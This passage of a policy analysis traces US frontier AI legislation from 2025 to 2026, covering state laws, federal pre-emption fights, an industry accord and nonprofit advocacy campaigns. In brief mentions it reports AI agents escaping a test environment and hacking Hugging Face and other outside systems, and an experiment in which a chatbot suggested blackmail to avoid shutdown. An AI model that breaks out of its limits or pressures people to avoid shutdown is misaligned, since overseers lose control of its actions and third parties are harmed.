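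California's use of the threshold from the White House's executive order is weak evidence of the nonprofits' influence. RAND supplied recommendations for that section of the order, but no public document appears to show who chose the number. Whoever chose it, the California sponsors had good reason to borrow it, because a threshold the White House had already adopted was easier to defend than one of their own.

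The threshold of 10^26 operations refers to the total performed in training. Nvidia's H100 chip manages roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice. At that rate, reaching the threshold would take one chip nearly 8,000 years, or 32,000 chips about three months. Only a rich company could do this in 2023. The Assembly committee's analysis at one point gives the unit as operations per second, which is a speed rather than a total. The error is harmless there, but it suggests that even a well-staffed legislature can have little technical expertise.

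A fixed computing threshold also goes out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and lets the regulator consider other evidence as well. SB 1047 would have let its board adjust the threshold. Under SB 53, the state's technology department will recommend changes each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, SB 53 won't cover those models until the legislature changes the threshold.

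### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, when SB 53 still dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute. Alex Bores, an Assembly member who, like Wiener, later ran for Congress, co-wrote the act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Violating its main rules would have carried fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

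Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. The text published by the New York State Senate shows that the amendment she signed the following March replaced the act's entire article of the business law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. The amendment also removed the ban on risky releases. Mondaq, citing Hochul's announcement, reported that the fines would fall to $1 million and $3 million.

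Copying another state's bill therefore worked against the people who wanted stronger rules. Wiener had scaled back SB 53 to get it past California's industry and governor, and New York then adopted that version instead of its own. When a group promotes a weak bill because it can pass, it also gives opponents in other states a respectable alternative to a strong one.

New York did keep some stricter provisions. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, as in the original act, and large developers must register, file disclosure statements and pay fees. The state's financial regulator has broad power to write and enforce rules, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) compares to its role in cybersecurity. A new office within the regulator will run the scheme. In September, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To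 Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported that the office had hired its first full-time employee and would add more staff.

WRFA also reported that companies would have to register from November. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027.

Illinois went further than either state. Its legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the law as modelled on those of California and New York and part of a push by states to set a national framework themselves. The law also requires a yearly independent audit of large developers, according to *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (ABC7 Chicago, 2026). Eight months before the Illinois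 vote, Wiener had given up a similar requirement that would not have started until 2030. The Illinois bill had broad support in the legislature, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026).

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. The Michigan bill's author, Sarah Lightner, is a Republican. Think tanks that are usually wary of regulation agree in part. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

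### The first year of SB 53

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit that had supported the bill, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for that model. The dispute exposed a weakness in the law, which is that companies can write their frameworks loosely enough to make violations hard to establish.

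In a more serious case later in the year, AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was close to what the law's supporters had warned about for years, yet Pho reports that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The September 2025 amendments help to explain why. The July version of the bill covered a loss of control that caused death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property", but the signed version covers one only if it kills or injures someone. The earlier wording might have covered the hack, depending on what the agents damaged. Wiener now says that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047.

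No company appears to have been fined under SB 53 so far. This could mean either that companies are complying or that the duties are too loose to break. Little official evidence is available because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first anonymised summary of these reports by 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblowers.

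The law's supporters already regard it as incomplete. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, says that more should follow the law and that California must make sure enough serious incidents are reported to the state. Legislators have begun to respond. In December, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator introduced a bill that includes "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the proposed Assure Act would put outside auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies.

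### Unelected drafters and a divided market

Critics of sponsored bills object that unelected people are writing the law. Hertel-Fernandez's findings partly support this objection, because a legislator without the staff to write a bill will also struggle to check one. In AI policy, the people who draft, study and apply the rules also come from a small circle. One of the *Trust but Verify* contributors has since joined the California emergency office that receives incident reports, and two have joined Coefficient Giving. Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's expert group, now works for Anthropic, which the law regulates.

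The defence of the sponsors' role is that elected politicians and their staff changed SB 53 at every stage, sometimes against the sponsors' wishes. The sponsors' names were on the public analyses from the start, and trade associations bargained over the same text. If the sponsors had controlled the process, the law would still require audits and include a $10 million fine. This defence is convincing for California, but less so for a state whose part-time legislature copies the law, since its members may never examine the choices made in California.

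Companies more often object that fifty sets of rules would split the national market. Even Anthropic, in its letter supporting SB 53, said that Congress was the better place to regulate frontier AI, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on rules. ITIF complained in 2024 that California was undercutting federal efforts, but two years later Congress still had not passed a frontier AI law.

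So far the states' laws mostly do not conflict. A company can use one safety framework in California and New York, and reporting within 72 hours meets both states' ordinary deadlines. Illinois's audit requirement adds a cost but is compatible with the other laws. California's SB 53 stops cities in the state from adding their own rules on frontier models, and it lets the state's emergency office accept reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict. The federal government is nevertheless trying to override state AI laws.

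The objection would be stronger if states moved from requiring disclosure to limiting development. A company can publish the same document in three states at little extra cost. But it cannot train the same model at different speeds for different states, so a speed limit in one large state could in effect apply to the whole country.

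## Federal bills and the fight over state laws

Four volunteers with no political experience founded the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in June 2023 to persuade Congress to pass a strong AI safety law. CAIP focused on Congress because a federal law would bind every American developer and Congress seldom repeals its laws. It published a complete model bill in April 2024. No member of Congress introduced the bill, and CAIP closed in 2025 after it ran out of money.

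### A model bill with no takers

CAIP called its bill the Responsible AI Act and revised it in April 2025 to appeal to Republicans. The revised bill would have required private auditors to check the most advanced models for catastrophic risks. A small federal office would have reviewed the audits and could have blocked the deployment of any model whose audit it found inadequate. The government would also have had emergency powers over a system that was escaping human control. Groups of people who had suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could have sued for compensation.

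Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, described the campaign in an appeal for donations shortly before it ended. CAIP averaged about six full-time staff and held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Many aides had never heard that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. Talk of pausing superintelligence research produced "blank stares", so CAIP asked for audits instead, and offices invited it back. But Green-Lowe thought any binding duty on American developers was still at the edge of what Congress would discuss. Most offices wanted to support only bills that could pass, and often asked what other groups thought of CAIP's ideas.

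He also blamed a distracted Congress that was passing very little. This helps explain why the bill did not pass, but not why nobody introduced it, since a bill needs only one member to introduce it and thousands are introduced in every Congress. The lack of an ally is a better explanation. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, a free draft helps an office do more of what it already wants to do. The sponsors of SB 1047 had found an office that already wanted such a bill, Scott Wiener's, but CAIP never found one.

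CAIP had more success with other people's bills. Green-Lowe reports that three offices of relatively senior members accepted its edits, such as strengthening a safety office or protecting its officials' financial independence. Those bills failed too. Outsiders cannot check the claim because he did not name the members, which would have breached Washington norms.

### How blocking works

It is easier to stop a federal bill than to pass one, because opponents need to win only once. Suppose a bill has a 70% chance at each of five stages. It becomes law about 17% of the time. Opponents who halve its chances at just one stage also halve its overall chances, to about 8%. (The numbers are invented.)

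Blocking federal bills that would override state laws became important to AI risk nonprofits when their main successes were in the states. Such a bill could cancel years of work in California and New York, and defeating it would keep the state laws in force without anyone in Congress having to agree about superintelligence. But supporters of pre-emption can try again with another bill, and they have done so repeatedly since 2025.

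### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban so that states that regulated AI could lose some federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him and then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

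The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called bills in California, New York and Michigan the three most significant recent state efforts on frontier AI. None had become law when the Senate voted, and a moratorium might have kept California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act from ever taking effect.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, campaigned against the moratorium, as did Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors. They worked alongside child-safety groups and social conservatives who had little interest in extinction risk. Forty attorneys general, 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors signed letters opposing the moratorium.

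Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so removing the moratorium required at least four Republican votes, even if every Democrat opposed it. The governors and Blackburn could reach those Republicans more easily than an AI risk nonprofit could. Governors were defending their own powers and would have objected without prompting. Blackburn publicly cited concerns about children, conservatives and performers, whose voices Tennessee law protects against AI imitation. The nonprofits probably helped keep the coalition informed and organised, but the moratorium might well have failed without them.

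The 99 votes also make the opposition look larger than it was. Once Blackburn had abandoned the compromise, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

### Another attempt, and an executive order

Supporters of pre-emption next tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out in December 2025. The newsletter Transformer wrote, in a post copied by Lightnews (2025), that the effort had "failed yet again". The defence act Congress passed that month did include narrower provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

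President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. An order cannot override a state statute, so he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules except those on child safety. This exemption suggests that child-safety groups had become too strong to oppose. Groups concerned about frontier models got no exemption. Governor Hochul nevertheless signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. The White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations in March 2026, and states kept passing AI laws, according to CSIS.

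SB 53 created a different problem. If Congress made California's law the national standard and barred states from going further, the nonprofits would have a federal law, but a weak one. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that transparency might be too slow in an emergency, and that federal experts should have legal authority to respond if they learned that a catastrophe was imminent.

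### Three years of pre-emption

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people used AI. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal version.

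Much of the draft's text came from those laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the rules on safety frameworks "closely track the state laws". The draft's revenue test and catastrophe thresholds also match SB 53's. SB 53's sponsors had wanted it to be a national model, and the draft copied parts of it but would also override it.

ARI had already begun running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Carson called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed overriding state laws.

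In *Congress Should Do Something*, LawAI's Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it pre-empted state law so broadly. Nonprofits faced this trade-off because Republicans such as Obernolte wanted one national rule and would not vote for a federal law without pre-emption.

Others also disliked the bargain. The Texas Republican Chip Roy called pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* mentions opposition from some companies and says many observers doubted the draft would leave committee. Within five days, Trahan told reporters she was open to changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework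 Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

She and Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its sponsors had narrowed the pre-emption during seven weeks of comments, according to a release collected by Capitol Releases, and the nonprofit Public Knowledge now supported the bill. But it would still override the three states' frontier laws. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to that override and to the lack of a whistleblower channel.

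### The September letter and the White House accord

That summer, AI agents belonging to several companies broke into outside systems. On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders about these incidents and about recent warnings from whistleblowers. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), had three main demands: binding government safety standards for advanced AI, independent testing of models before companies use them internally or release them, and freedom for states to add stricter rules.

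The letter's signatories included the Center for AI Safety's 501(c)(4), the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed, although AI risk is not their main concern. Public Knowledge, which had endorsed the FRONTIER Act in July, signed too, and the letter asked for more than that bill offered.

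Thirteen days later Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- controls within the company that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
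- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

The accord partly met the letter's demand for independent testing but created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei considered it only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The two reactions have different implications for Congress, because a company that has already promised audits can argue either that a law would add little to its burden or that no law is needed.

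The White House has since put some pressure behind the promise by giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It had also begun to control releases informally. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch in July.

### Anthropic's draft bill

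On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Safety groups had often counted Anthropic as an ally because it had endorsed SB 53, but many criticised the draft. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains their objections.

Outside evaluators would have assessed each developer's models and practices, but the evaluators could have certified themselves, and the Commerce Department could not have set standards for them. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. To stop a dangerous model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have given no special weight to the department's judgment or the evaluators'. The court would have had to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public, but Encode's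 Nathan Calvin pointed out that the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

The draft would also have overridden the states' frontier laws and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to block a model than it is now. Hashim criticizes the draft throughout but considers its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

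Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded within days that the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The nonprofits and other critics seem to have changed the company's lobbying position, although Cimino did not say how far the revision would go. Because of the leak, this is one of the few federal drafts in this field with a known outside author.

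### The December bills

By 4 December Congress had three serious frontier AI bills to consider (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

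| The letter's demand | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards set by government | No | Government approval needed before release | Yes |
| Independent testing | By verification organisations | By verification organisations | By government evaluators inside companies |
| Stronger state laws survive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Republican backer | None | None | Maloy, of Utah |

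The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the letter and in some respects goes beyond it. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a minimum of human oversight, so CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act would not apply for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt models, however, would take effect almost immediately.

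All three bills leave stronger state laws in place. This gives the states more protection than Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had required, since its principles for a federal law would accept narrow pre-emption on certain conditions. Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the bills, said she wanted to leave room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Her defence of her state's powers helped the nonprofits, as the governors' defence of theirs had in 2025.

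### Who wrote the text

No public document credits an AI risk nonprofit with a particular clause in any of the three bills. The origins of the June draft that preceded them are better documented. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the draft incorporated several earlier bipartisan bills, including one to give CAISI a statutory basis. Much of the rest came from the state laws.

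California's computing threshold reached Congress the same way. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. But the July bill dropped California's revenue test and instead classified the larger developers by their spending on AI development over three years.

Members of Congress acknowledge outside help in general terms. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the July bill, thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for improving it. Beyer said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text from "experts and safety leaders".

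Shared language is weaker evidence of influence here than it was with California's threshold. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", which echoes both Carson's complaint in June and the September letter, but people have used that phrase in arguments about pre-emption for decades. Verification organisations are a more distinctive idea. Fathom, a nonprofit whose co-founder Andrew Freedman wants a competitive market of independent verifiers, praised the FRONTIER Act in July in a release collected by Capitol Releases. That is consistent with Fathom having shaped the bill, but Fathom may simply have agreed with it.

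CAIP's model bill combined mandatory audits, an office with the power to block AI models, emergency powers and liability more than a year before the incidents. Green-Lowe had predicted that Congress might act after a "warning shot" and would then turn to people it already knew for a plan. The first half of his prediction looks correct, but CAIP had closed by then.

### Incidents or advocacy

The year's events explain much of the change in Congress. Bullock dates the shift in the White House to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. A bipartisan "kill switch" bill followed an OpenAI incident in July, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) cited rogue AI agents and warnings from experts and executives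 as reasons to legislate.

Some of the pressure also came from AI companies' own employees. Rep. Whitesides's office says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly" to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies.

Pre-emption offers a rough way to separate the causes. Safety groups opposed it in much the same terms in June, July and September, but the July bill still overrode the states' frontier laws and the December bills did not. Something other than the groups' position therefore probably made the difference. It may have been the incidents, or the November elections, in which Democrats won control of the next Congress and so had less need of a Republican partner. Obernolte, who had wanted pre-emption, is not a sponsor of Trahan's revised bill.

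It is more plausible that nonprofits influenced what the bills contain than when they appeared. The hacking of a company could have led Congress to a narrow cybersecurity law, or to nothing beyond the White House accord. But by the time lawmakers wanted to act, nonprofits had spent years promoting audits, binding standards and a role for the states, and could point to existing state laws.

### Still no vote

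Federal AI bills have made little progress so far. In mid-September senators said that three other AI bills were not moving, including one from Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the July version went to committee the day it was introduced and was still pending there in September.

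Neither chamber had voted on any of the three main bills by 4 December. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Trump, who has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, could veto any bill the next Congress passes.

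## Open letters and media campaigns

The Center for AI Policy had a finished bill, but few people in Congress were ready to consider it. Open letters and media campaigns are meant to make officials more willing to consider such proposals. Famous scientists sign a statement, which makes a fringe worry respectable enough for a senator or minister to repeat. Reporters cover it, voters and colleagues ask officials about it, and the officials look for a way to respond. If the campaign has no proposal of its own, others may supply one, including rival groups or the AI companies themselves.

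The table lists the main texts. Its signature counts for 2015 and 2017 come from Belfield, and most of the later counts come from the organisers.

| Date | Text and organiser | Signatories | Demand | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Letter on safe and beneficial AI (Future of Life Institute) | Over 8,000 people | More research on safety | None apparent |
| July 2015 | Letter on autonomous weapons (Future of Life Institute) | 4,500 AI and robotics researchers | A ban on such weapons | UN talks, already under way, continued |
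| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles (Future of Life Institute) | Several thousand AI researchers | Voluntary principles | California's legislature endorsed them in a 2018 resolution |
| March 2023 | Pause letter (Future of Life Institute) | Over 30,000 people | A six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Twelve members of the European Parliament published a reply |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement (Center for AI Safety) | Several hundred scientists, executives and public figures | Make extinction risk a global priority | The European Commission's president quoted it in a speech |
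| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement (Future of Life Institute) | Almost 65,000 people | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public accepts it | None apparent |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* (AI company employees) | 1,171 employees | US support for tools to slow automated AI research | A House bill "responds directly" to it |

### The early letters and the weapons talks

The first 2015 letter called for research, which the signatories could largely do themselves. The Asilomar principles, which came from a conference in California, were not binding, and neither was the state resolution that endorsed them. But they were widely imitated, and Belfield counts more than a dozen sets of AI principles that other groups published afterwards.

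The weapons letter contained a specific demand, and governments already had a UN forum in which to consider it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in early 2013. Later that year, governments agreed to use a UN convention that also covers landmines and blinding lasers to discuss weapons that select and kill targets on their own. AI researchers had helped start this process, but the letter came two years later, so it could not have put the subject on the agenda.

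In November 2017, Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) showed diplomats in Geneva a short film called "Slaughterbots", in which swarms of palm-sized drones use face recognition to hunt down politicians and students. Millions of people watched it online, but the Geneva talks stalled. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a treaty, and ten years after the letter there was still none. Landmine campaigners had avoided the same obstacle in the 1990s by moving to a separate process that willing governments could complete without the others. They could also point to people who had been injured, while Belfield notes that nobody could produce casualty figures for weapons that armies had not yet used.

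Letters to employers got quicker results. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected weapons project with an arms company, and KAIST soon said it would not do such work. That month 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI contract with the Pentagon, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. In both cases the signatories could withhold their own labour, which gave them leverage they did not have over diplomats in Geneva.

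### Two statements in 2023

FLI published the pause letter about a week after GPT-4's release. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not pause voluntarily. It listed measures such as audits and liability but did not include a draft law. No leading developer paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

In April, twelve European legislators working on the AI Act replied to the letter. They shared some of its concerns, rejected its more alarmist claims and called for a world summit on AI. Unlike American legislators, they could act on their concerns within months because the Act was already under negotiation.

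The extinction statement is a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that experts could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the text was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many shared that concern. A researcher who is privately worried may stay silent for fear of looking foolish, but has less reason to fear this once hundreds of respected colleagues have signed the same sentence and everyone knows it.

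The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists signatories who were hard to dismiss, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The statement proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it.

Politicians quickly took up the sentence. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in September 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how to assess such risks, notes that the question had by then also reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, ahead of Britain's AI summit that November. ControlAI later cited the same scientists and company heads in the statement it asked British politicians to sign.

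But the sentence contained no policy for officials to enact. Altman had proposed licensing to a Senate subcommittee two weeks before he signed it, and the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with the companies that summer. The Center for AI Safety's sister organisation had no bill of its own to promote until SB 1047 in February 2024.

### From superintelligence to the pace of research

The 2025 statement was more demanding, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". It did not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. Stuart Russell, who signed it, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

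This time FLI had recruited well beyond computer science. Signatories included Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. The coalition had become politically broader but had lost the heads of the AI companies. FLI's lists of prominent names did not include Altman, Hassabis or Amodei.

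Bernie Sanders's bill in Washington and Alex Sobel's in London both sought to prohibit superintelligence, but their similar aims are weak evidence that the statement prompted them. ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill, while a different group had collected the statement's signatures.

FLI's next text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), was published in March and made more specific demands. It calls for a ban on legal personhood for AI, mandatory labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The declaration's backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. FLI and the Institute for Family Studies signed the letter to Senate leaders together six months after the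 declaration.

The clearest link between a public statement and a bill is that George Whitesides's office presented his monitoring bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI research, because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. It does not ask anyone to slow down. It had 1,134 signatories when *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on it in July, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Because the signatories were industry insiders, it is unclear how much credit any nonprofit deserves.

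Other campaigns now send signatures directly to legislators. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, led by online creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers between them, calls for a global slowdown. It collects each American signatory's postcode to send the signature to the right member of Congress, and the Center for AI Safety planned to deliver the names in Washington and Brussels that autumn. World leaders were by then discussing the subject at the United Nations. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls on FLI's behalf but complained that the situation required practical solutions.

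### Advertising and paid creators

FLI launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human in February 2026, with up to $8 million to spend, more than the Center for AI Safety's yearly budget. The ads began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*. According to Cardinal & Pine (2026), North Carolina's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online ads to persuade state lawmakers that time was running out.

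The campaign's launch focused on work and children. One ad praises the hands that "carve, shape, teach and care", and the launch featured a mother who had sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. FLI seems to have concluded that these subjects move voters more than the risk of extinction does.

Groups also pay people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. A ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. FLI has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

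Views are a poor measure of persuasion. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, said after the sponsored episode that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Chasing views also encourages exaggeration. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper. It then got 10 million views.

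In November 2026, MIRI returned to the subject of extinction with a film intended for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, rcc (2026) objected that the film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone, and that viewers might confuse the term with Trump's new name for ordinary AI. Another reader thought the film would do well enough with people who already distrusted AI companies.

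The AI industry advertises too. *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (Axios, 2025) reports that Build American AI, an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, planned a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal rules in place of state ones. *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by July 2026 AI companies were running ads to win back the public. No published study appears to compare opinion in the five states where FLI ran ads with opinion in similar states that did not get them, so the effect of the $8 million is unknown.

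### Grants for journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places fellows in newsrooms, much as Horizon places them in congressional offices. According to its *Fellowship* page, fellows train for three months and then work at a news organisation for nine. Tarbell pays their salaries, and the host's editors direct their work. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

Tarbell has received about $26.0 million since 2022, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Coefficient Giving provided 89% of it. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee and early investor in Anthropic, gave 8%, and FLI gave $150,000, or 0.6%. In October 2026 Tarbell promised another $10 million in grants to news organisations by the end of 2027 (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first grants, both to the American public broadcaster NPR, were $480,000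 for a video podcast and $250,000 for separate work (Abu-Fadel 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

A dispute over editorial independence began in autumn 2025, when a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it, including FLI. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that FLI helped fund Tarbell, and NBC added a disclosure to the article. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tani (2025) describes OpenAI as frustrated with who paid for the story, not with the reporting. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the centre "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles".

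The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 Tarbell fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. This is weak evidence of bias, since Tarbell pays the fellows to cover AI. Many of the stories were about deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres, which are not the main concerns of AI risk nonprofits. The review also found some favourable stories about AI.

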